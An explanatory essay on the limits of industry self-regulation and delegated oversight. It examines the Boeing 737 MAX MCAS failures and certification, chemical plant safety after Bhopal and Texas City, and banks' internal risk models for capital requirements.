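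Boeing tried to solve this with small metal vanes on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. If that reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily and could do so repeatedly.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer further, because the MAX had not met the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

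Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing could have used both without buying more sensors. It accepted the single-sensor design because it expected pilots to correct a false activation quickly, and it did not classify MCAS as critical to safety. Comparing the sensors might have required a new pilot procedure for when the readings disagreed, which would have put the training goal at risk. But Boeing's confidence in pilots is enough on its own to explain the choice.

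That confidence was misplaced. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, and Boeing recorded about four seconds as typical. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing planned to sell thousands of these aircraft, so some of their pilots were bound to respond slowly, even though one test does not show that most would. Boeing noted the result in at least six versions of an internal document. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or airlines, though the rules did not require it to.

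Engineers also raised concerns. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS dangerous. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety problem. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot who fought the system could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. The pilots in both crashes faced that situation.

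### What regulators and pilots were told

In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact." They decided to use the name only within the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer on older 737s. Boeing's record of the issue also mentioned the cost to Boeing and airlines of changing manuals and training.

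On March 30, 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, and investigators could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the change to MCAS. He later told investigators that he had not known about the ten-second test, or that the system used one sensor and could activate repeatedly. Poor communication among Boeing's own staff may therefore explain some of its failure to inform the FAA.

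Boeing denied hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators found that the FAA knew MCAS existed, but that Boeing had given the details in pieces to separate groups, which made the system's importance hard to see.

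Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that Boeing left MCAS out of training materials to avoid giving pilots more detail than was useful. That may have been part of the reason, but the 2013 minutes are clear evidence that Boeing staff also wanted to avoid extra training and scrutiny.

### Equipment that Boeing left out

In 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed synthetic airspeed for the MAX. This system, already on the 787, computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

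Boeing also avoided adding a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. New airliner designs had commonly included one since 1982, and the 737 was the only Boeing airliner still on sale without one. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that complying with the current standard for alerts would bring considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect pilot training. They planned to ask for an exception, arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and wanted the finance department's help with the "cost story."

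The FAA granted the exception. Weighing cost against safety was reasonable, but the FAA relied on Boeing for the cost estimate, and Boeing had a strong interest in a high one, as carmakers did with air bags. Some experts think a modern alerting system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes, when several warnings went off at once.

Boeing also saved on testing. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours of work from repeat tests of the MAX's electronics. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator.

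Boeing intended an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. The alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell airlines until after the first crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

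### Certification by Boeing employees

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and regulators in other countries do the same. These employees know the aircraft better than outside inspectors can. The FAA is supposed to delegate routine, well-understood work and review new or safety-critical designs itself.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. The Boeing employees who did this work, called authorized representatives, were supposed to act for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded reported "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

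One representative approved the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. At least four knew about the ten-second test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Representatives did not always break the rules by staying silent, so stricter enforcement would not have been enough.

FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts too. In late 2018 Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the 787's wings, where the foil helped prevent lightning from igniting fuel. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change in February 2019, but managers reversed the decision a week later. An FAA official told investigators that Boeing had gained leverage by building the wings first, since a refusal would then cost it millions of dollars. The FAA's head of aviation safety saw nothing wrong with building before approval,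 because the manufacturer takes the financial risk.

### The crashes and their causes

On October 28, 2018, a newly replaced sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

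Boeing and the FAA then sent pilots instructions that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

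Some accounts put more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record and a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. A mechanic offered photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. At Ethiopian Airlines, the first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator.

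Inexperience is a weak explanation for the Lion Air crash, since the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. A safe design has to allow for sensor failure, even though better maintenance might have prevented the Lion Air crash and the previous day's flight showed that pilots could recover. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies but that manufacturers should not build traps into the aircraft.

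Cost explains only some of Boeing's mistakes. Boeing gained little by having MCAS rely on one of the two sensors already installed, and its failure to repeat the safety analysis seems at least partly due to bad engineering management. Cost best explains the gaps in what pilots knew, but simulator training would have helped only if it had covered a false MCAS activation.

CBS News reported that Boeing acknowledged its assumptions about pilots' response times were wrong and that the company said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the crashes and its own mistakes. The FAA replied that it was already making changes based on its own and independent reviews. However, an unfinished internal FAA review of MCAS from before the second crash had found no violation of the agency's rules.

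### What Boeing saved and what it lost

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated saving from updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | $7 billion |
| Discount owed to Southwest if the FAA required simulator training, firm orders only | at least $200 million |
| The same, if Southwest used all its options | at least $391 million |
| Cost of the crashes to Boeing by January 2020 | nearly $19 billion |

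Boeing's $19 billion loss was almost 50 times the larger Southwest figure of $391 million. If Boeing saved only that $391 million by avoiding simulator training, the decision made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. The real saving was larger, because other airlines also wanted to avoid the training, and some might have bought from Airbus instead. But Boeing could have afforded the discount of $1 million per aircraft. It was less than a tenth of the average profit that Moody's estimated, although a large customer like Southwest may already have been paying a lower price.

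Boeing was not short of money, unlike the small, unprofitable airlines that had more accidents in Rose's study. From 2013 to 2019, the company spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends. The economist William Lazonick argued that this spending may have left too little for testing and safety analysis.

An airline's shareholders typically lose little after a crash, but Boeing lost billions because regulators grounded every MAX. The threat of such a loss should have been a strong reason to be careful, but it did not deter Boeing's managers because they did not believe that MCAS was dangerous.

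Airlines also lost money. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each grounded MAX, which added up to the value of the $1 million discount in about 15 days. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### The 2020 law and the new models

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the law added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how pilots interact with an aircraft.

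The FAA approved the smallest model, the MAX 7, on August 3, 2026, more than eight years after its first flight. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reported that before approving it, the FAA required new flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

The largest model, the MAX 10, followed on October 20 and was the first commercial aircraft that the FAA certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. It has an improved angle-of-attack system. In its announcement, Boeing (2026) also promoted the low cost per seat and the design features that the MAX models share, so similarity between models is still a selling point.

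The approval also set deadlines for other 737s. Ryan reports that from October 2027, newly certified 737s must have improved crew alerts and better protection against false angle-of-attack readings. Existing MAX aircraft must have the changes by October 2029, eleven years after the first crash. The changes include a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Unlike the original angle-of-attack display, which airlines could decline to save money, these changes are mandatory.

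## Requiring a management system: chemical plants after Bhopal and Texas City

The FAA could require the same cockpit alerts in every 737 MAX, but chemical plants differ too much for one list of equipment to suit them all. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a voluntary code for managing dangerous processes. The US government later required a safety management system by law. That law covered BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005.

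### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant. The water set off a reaction that heated the liquid until gas burst through a safety valve and spread over the surrounding neighborhoods.

Several safeguards could have slowed or contained the leak. The refrigeration unit for the tank had been off for months, reportedly to save money. The flare tower, which should have burned escaping gas, was out of service because workers had removed a section of corroded pipe. A scrubber meant to neutralize the gas was on standby and was too small for the release.

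People still disagree about how the water got in. Many former workers believe it ran through connected pipes while a crew washed out a nearby line without first sealing it off. Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee deliberately attached a hose to the tank. Sabotage would not explain why the refrigeration and the flare were out of use.

### The industry's voluntary code

Bhopal hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis than before it. Each company therefore had a reason to care how its rivals ran their plants.

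In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, created Responsible Care, a program that required members to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered areas including pollution and process safety. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the reports, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

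A company could therefore join to improve its reputation and change very little. To test this, King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than similar companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards.

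When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is better evidence that the program failed to speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing three to four years of that decline.

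### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists found better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a cut of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. If companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join, a simple comparison would make the program look worse than it was. The economists therefore looked for something that affected whether a company joined but had no direct effect on its accidents, and chose the share of its toxic emissions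 that came from hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so those with a high share gave up little by joining.

The 69.3% estimate is hard to believe. It implies that without the program, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The economists also estimated that, per 100 plants, the program prevented 5.75 accidents of the kinds most closely related to its codes. Those accidents are a subset of the total, so the program cannot have prevented more of them than of all accidents. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

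A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a cut of roughly 30%. This is more plausible, but matching can adjust only for differences that appear in the data.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that companies reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents cost them money. An explosion destroys equipment and raises insurance premiums, and a manager can lower the risk partly by focusing more on safety. Cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment and earns the company little.

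Responsible Care has required independent certification of every participant since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so these evaluations describe an earlier, weaker version of the program. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programs need impartial checks and pressure from outside the industry.

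### What the 1992 rule requires

In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The next year Congress ordered OSHA and the EPA to write rules to prevent chemical disasters. OSHA's process safety management rule took effect in May 1992. It applies to any process that contains more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous chemical, or more than 10,000 pounds of flammable material.

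Several of its requirements build on one another:

- **Process safety information.** The company records the safe limits of each process and the design of its equipment, including the relief valves that release excess pressure.
- **Hazard analysis.** It uses those records to work out what could go wrong and which safeguards would prevent it.
- **Mechanical integrity.** It inspects, tests and maintains the equipment.
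- **Management of change.** It reviews the risks before altering chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures.

The company decides which accidents are plausible and which safeguards are good enough, much as a bank may calculate its own capital requirement. It must document that its equipment follows good industry practice, but industry associations often write the guidelines that define good practice. The rule does not require a refinery to install a flare or an automatic shutdown system.

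The EPA's risk management rule followed in 1996 and covers about 15,000 sites. It is meant to protect the public as well as workers. For refineries and other high-risk sites, it requires much the same precautions as OSHA's rule. Companies must also send the EPA their accident history and an estimate of the worst possible release. BP estimated that the worst release at Texas City would be a cloud of hydrogen fluoride that could seriously harm people up to 25 miles away, an area with 550,000 residents.

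### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, which broke the written procedure. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower. Just after 1 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet, but the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

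The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the relief valves, which emptied into a drum with a 113-foot stack open to the air. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. The accident cost more than $1.5 billion.

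The operators made serious mistakes, but the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) thought that blaming them would miss the main causes. The operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had not assigned an extra operator to the control board, although a staffing review had recommended one for every startup of the unit. BP had also cut its central training staff from 28 to 8.

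BP had carried out the hazard analyses that OSHA required but had not considered in them that the tower might overfill, so it did not treat the level gauge as critical or give it priority for maintenance. Managers knew before the startup that the gauge was faulty and went ahead anyway. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, should have checked before the first hazard analysis in 1993 whether the relief system could cope with an emergency, but did not. BP had not done so either, and its deadline for the study had slipped to March 31, 2005, eight days after the explosion.

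OSHA's rule did not require BP to review the safety effects of budget cuts, mergers or staff reductions, because its management-of-change requirement applies only to physical and procedural changes. The CSB recommended extending the requirement to organizational changes.

### Budget cuts and the missing flare

The 25% cut that BP ordered in 1999 followed earlier cuts by Amoco. Maintenance spending fell by 41% during the 1990s, according to BP's internal report of 2002. Capital spending on safe operation and on health, safety and the environment fell by 78% in the ten years to 2002. The head of another BP refinery considered the 1999 target unsafe and refused to meet it in full, but Texas City came close to meeting it. BP executives then told Texas City to cut capital spending by another 25% in 2005, although the refinery had just had three major accidents in a year.

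A flare system with a large enough drum could have held the liquid and burned off the vapor. Amoco's own safety standard called for replacing open stacks during major modifications, but Amoco and later BP repeatedly put off the replacement.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Amoco sets aside no separate money to replace open stacks, because it does not expect regulators to require it |
| 1993 | Amoco rejects a $400 million project to replace the stacks and the refinery's sewers |
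| 1994 | OSHA withdraws a citation over a similar stack after Amoco says it has followed an industry guideline |
| 1997 | Amoco replaces the worn-out drum and stack with similar equipment |
| 2002 | BP builds a flare line for another unit and saves $150,000 by making it too small to serve this one as well |
| 2003 | BP drops plans to convert the stacks from a pollution project whose cost has risen from $6 million to $89 million |

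The $150,000 was only the saving from a narrower pipe, and connecting the unit to the flare would have cost more. If connecting it had cost $10 million, and an accident meant a loss of $1.5 billion, the flare would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of such an accident by more than about 0.7 percentage points over its life. The stack had already had eight serious releases of flammable material, and neither company had investigated them.

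### A low injury rate

Texas City's recorded injury rate was a third of the industry average. OSHA's measure of injuries excludes deaths, so the rate did not include the three workers killed at the refinery in 2004. It mostly counts common injuries such as falls, which a company can reduce without repairing gauges. BP's safety goals and rewards focused on these injuries, and the CSB concluded that the low rate gave the company a misleading picture of the danger.

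At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel reported serious process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries and faulted the company for relying too much on injury rates. The panel did not investigate the causes of the explosion.

BP's managers also had more accurate warnings. A 2003 audit found the refinery's equipment in poor condition. Another review that year found that the part of the refinery where the explosion later happened fell below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 maintenance measures. Staff also marked unmet safety requirements as complete. OSHA's rule required BP to look for hazards and keep records, but fixing the hazards still depended on managers spending money.

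### How rarely inspectors came

OSHA's main way of enforcing the rule was supposed to be a planned, comprehensive inspection that could last weeks or months. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine planned inspections in the industries OSHA had singled out as most dangerous, and none at a refinery. States that run their own programs carried out 48. These industries had about 2,800 plants, so at the combined federal and state pace, a plant would get a planned inspection about once every 500 years on average. Inspectors made another 106 visits after accidents, complaints or referrals, but these were usually narrower.

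An OSHA official told the CSB that the agency had only one fully trained and experienced team for this work, with three or four inspectors. OSHA also chose most of its targets by injury rate, so a refinery like Texas City attracted little attention. In the 20 years before the explosion, at least ten workers died at the refinery, and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines from it. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations and fined BP more than $21 million, the largest penalty OSHA had issued at the time.

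Other regulators inspected far more often. Five engineers in Contra Costa County, California, visited each of the county's 48 covered sites every three years. Britain inspected each of its nine refineries every year and spent 80 to 150 days on each inspection. But more inspections do not guarantee safety. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had several serious incidents in 2000, and the company failed to apply the lessons from those incidents at Texas City.

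### Whether the rule reduced accidents

There is little good evidence on whether OSHA's rule reduced accidents. It applied to every covered plant at about the same time, so there is no similar group of plants to compare them with. Major accidents are also too rare for a few years of data to show much. Companies first had to send the EPA their accident histories in 1999, seven years after OSHA's rule took effect. The studies of Responsible Care don't answer the question either, because they compare members with non-members, and both were subject to the same regulations.

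The Texas City explosion happened at one plant among thousands, so it does not show that the rule failed overall. The rule already required much of what BP neglected, and stricter enforcement might have prevented the accident without any change to its text.

### The rules in 2026

The EPA expanded its risk management rule in 2017, repealed several of the main additions in 2019 and expanded it again in March 2024. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026) proposed to reverse or weaken many of the 2024 changes, including those on third-party audits, safer technology and where companies may place buildings and equipment.

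The EPA expects the proposal to save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The EPA wants to remove burdensome requirements when no specific data show that they reduce accidental releases. For rare disasters, such data could take decades to collect. Leaving aside inflation and the value of lives, the provisions would cover their cost if they prevented one accident as expensive as Texas City about every six years, but nobody knows whether they would.

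Releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). This increase does not show whether the 2024 provisions would have helped. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), but the EPA had apparently not issued one by early December.

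Enforcement may also weaken. In June, a House committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut funding for worker-protection agencies, according to *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies* (Poydock, 2026).

The Trump administration also wants to close the Chemical Safety Board, whose future was still uncertain in June 2026. The board cannot issue fines or rules, but its investigators traced the Texas City explosion to budget decisions in London, while OSHA's citations dealt with violations at the refinery. The administration had already moved to eliminate the board when a chemical tank failed in Longview, Washington, on May 26, killing 11 people (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*).

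## Letting firms measure their own risk: bank capital rules

Many large banks estimate the risks used to set their own capital requirements, just as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A bank that reports less risk can operate with less capital.

Suppose a bank makes $100 of loans, using $95 from depositors and other lenders and $5 of capital from its shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $3, the shareholders bear the loss and everyone else still gets their money back. If borrowers fail to repay $6, the bank cannot pay all its debts. With $10 of capital, it could survive either loss.

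### Why banks call capital costly

Shareholders take the first losses, so they expect a higher return than depositors and other lenders do. If shareholders expect 13% a year and lenders accept 3%, replacing $5 of debt with capital for every $100 of loans seems to cost the bank an extra 50 cents a year.

That sum assumes that shareholders would still demand 13% after the bank had become safer. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, argued that a company's shareholders would accept less. In a market without taxes, bankruptcy costs or government guarantees, the total cost of funding depends on the risk of what a company owns, however it divides that risk between shareholders and lenders. The return that shareholders require is

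r_E = r_A + (D/E)(r_A − r_D),

where r_A is the return that investors as a whole require on the company's assets, r_D is the interest rate on its debt, D is its debt and E is its capital. The table applies this to the $100 bank, with r_A at 3.5% and r_D at 3%.

| Capital | Return shareholders require | Paid to shareholders | Paid to lenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 13% | $0.65 | $2.85 | $3.50 |
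| $10 | 8% | $0.80 | $2.70 | $3.50 |

In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig built on this argument and proposed that banks fund 20 to 30% of their total assets with capital. They accepted that real banks pay taxes and benefit from guarantees, but thought bankers drew the wrong conclusion from both.

Banks can deduct interest from taxable profit but not dividends. In the example, doubling the capital cuts deductible interest by 15 cents, which at the US corporate tax rate of 21% costs the bank about 3 cents a year. Losing some of the benefit of government guarantees can cost it more. Insured depositors, and lenders who expect a government rescue, will accept a low interest rate even from a bank with little capital. A bank that replaces their money with capital gives up part of that subsidy. Taxpayers gain what the bank loses in both cases, so these costs help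 explain why bankers resist higher capital requirements but are a weaker argument for keeping requirements low.

Other evidence is less favorable to Admati and Hellwig's argument. Baker and Wurgler (2015), in *Do Strict Capital Requirements Raise the Cost of Capital?*, found that shareholders in safer American banks had not accepted lower returns. They estimated that increasing capital by ten percentage points of risk-weighted assets would add 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points to a bank's annual funding cost.

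A bank can also raise its ratio by lending less. In 2011 European regulators told a group of large banks to reach a higher capital ratio by the following June. Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and Wix (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, compared these banks with similar ones outside the group. The banks in the group met the target by cutting their risk-weighted assets rather than raising new capital, and companies that depended on them grew more slowly. Regulators can limit such cuts by requiring a dollar amount of new capital instead of a ratio, or by stopping dividends until the bank has built up the capital.

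### Capital before the international rules

American banks once had far more capital than any modern rule requires. Berger, Herring and Szegö (1995), in *The Role of Capital in Financial Institutions*, put it at more than 50% of assets in 1840. The ratio fell for a century, to between 6 and 8% in the 1940s, and stayed there for decades. Capital fell partly because the government took over protecting depositors, above all through deposit insurance in 1933. An insured depositor has no reason to accept a lower interest rate from a safer bank, so the premium a bank could earn for safety (w in the earlier model) shrank. Banks also became better at spreading their risks, so the fall in capital overstates the fall in safety.

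In December 1981 US regulators set numerical minimums for bank capital for the first time, but exempted the 17 largest international banks until 1983. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not repay its foreign debts, which threatened several of those banks. Congress then told regulators to strengthen bank capital at home and to press other governments to do the same.

American bankers objected that a stricter rule at home would send business to Japanese banks, which had less capital and were taking a growing share of international lending. This is the case in the earlier model where adoption is profitable only if rivals adopt too. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so their governments had good reason to negotiate. The Basel Committee agreed on its accord in 1988.

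The accord did less to level competition than American banks had hoped. Japan won the right for its banks to count 45% of their unrealized gains on shares toward their capital. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, tracked bank share prices in seven countries during the negotiations and found that only Japanese banks' shareholders gained, by about 32%. Much of the extra capital disappeared when Japan's stock market fell in the 1990s.

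### One loan book, two requirements

The accord sets a minimum for a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. In 1988 the Committee set the weights: 0% for loans to the governments of most rich countries, 20% for loans to banks in those countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for nearly all loans to companies.

The table shows the same $1 billion of company loans under that fixed weight and under a 50% weight from a bank's own model.

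| | Fixed weight, 100% | Bank's own model, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Capital required at 8% | $80 million | $40 million |
| Ratio if the bank has $80 million of capital | 8% | 16% |
| Capital left if the bank starts at the minimum and loses $50 million | $30 million | −$10 million |

With the lower weight, a bank can double its capital ratio without raising capital or making its loans safer. If the loans are half as risky as the fixed weight implies, a loss of $50 million is much less likely and the lower requirement is reasonable. If they are not, the bank has too little capital but reports a ratio that makes it look strong.

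### How a bank's model sets the weight

The Basel Committee let banks use their own models for trading risk in 1996 and for loan risk in 2004, in its second accord, Basel II. Under the internal-ratings approach, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates three numbers for each loan. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower stops paying within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt the bank would then lose, after selling any collateral. The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe when they default.

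Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. For a $1 million loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, that is $4,500 a year, which the bank should cover through the interest it charges. Capital is for worse years, when many borrowers default together. The Committee's formula for the capital needed per dollar of exposure is

K = LGD × (PD* − PD) × m,

where m is an adjustment for the length of the loan and PD* is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The Committee calculates PD* as

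PD* = N[(N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)].

N is the cumulative normal distribution, the standard bell curve, and R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The Committee sets R and m, so the bank cannot choose them directly. For a company with a PD of 1%, R is about 0.19 and PD* is about 14%. With an LGD of 45% and a loan of two and a half years, K is 7.4%. Dividing by 8% gives a risk weight of 92%.

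The table shows how the requirement changes with the PD if everything else stays the same. It leaves out a 6% surcharge that Basel II originally added.

| PD | Risk weight | Capital for $1 billion of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | $56 million |
| 1% | 92% | $74 million |
| 1.5% | 106% | $84 million |
| 2% | 115% | $92 million |

Banks on the simpler "foundation" version estimate only the PD, and regulators supply the other inputs for company loans, while banks on the advanced version estimate all three. The supervisor must approve the system first in both cases. Under Basel II, a bank had to show that it had used similar ratings for at least three years, based its default estimates on at least five years of data, and used the same ratings in its lending decisions.

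The supervisor approves the rating system but cannot check every estimate. Mistakes also take years to show. If a bank predicts that 10 of its 1,000 borrowers will default in a year and 15 do, the model may be too optimistic or the year may have been bad.

### Evidence that banks underreport risk

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between their own models and a traditional approach. Banks that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so a single bank had loans under both systems. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the central bank's records of individual loans to compare the two. The banks using models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than loans under the traditional approach, but higher default and loss rates.

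If a bank reports a probability of default of 1% when the true figure is 1.5 to 2%, the formula requires 13 to 20% less capital than it should. The financial crisis began soon after the reform and might have made any forecast look too low, but it also hit loans under the traditional approach. The banks also charged higher interest on loans in the model group, which suggests their lending staff knew about the extra risk. In the 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues add that banks with more to gain underreported risk more, and that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

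In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower on the same terms. The banks in a syndicate should estimate about the same risk, and differences between borrowers cannot explain gaps between their estimates. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they probably contained less information.

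In the 2014 version of their paper, Plosser and Santos found that the probability of default for banks' whole portfolios differed by up to one percentage point, enough to improve a capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%. As with the unprofitable airlines in Rose's study, the banks under the most financial pressure had the worst record.

Among nine banks that shared loans, estimates of the probability of default varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that both differences between credit models and banks' incentives contribute to the spread of estimates for the same loan. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a bank reporting a low estimate is cheating.

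Trading risk is easier to check because banks see their results every day. A bank using its own model estimates its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the 1996 rules, it must hold capital of at least three times that estimate, measured over a ten-day period. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed the daily estimate about 2.5 times in a year of 250 trading days. The multiplier stays at three for up to four such breaches a year, then rises in steps to four at ten breaches.

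In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these breaches at large international banks. Banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their capital fell, which means they had been reporting too little risk. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress and at banks with large trading operations. Turbulent markets can reduce capital and cause breaches at the same time, so they also ran a test using the steps in the penalty, which change what a bank can gain from underreporting, and it supported their explanation too.

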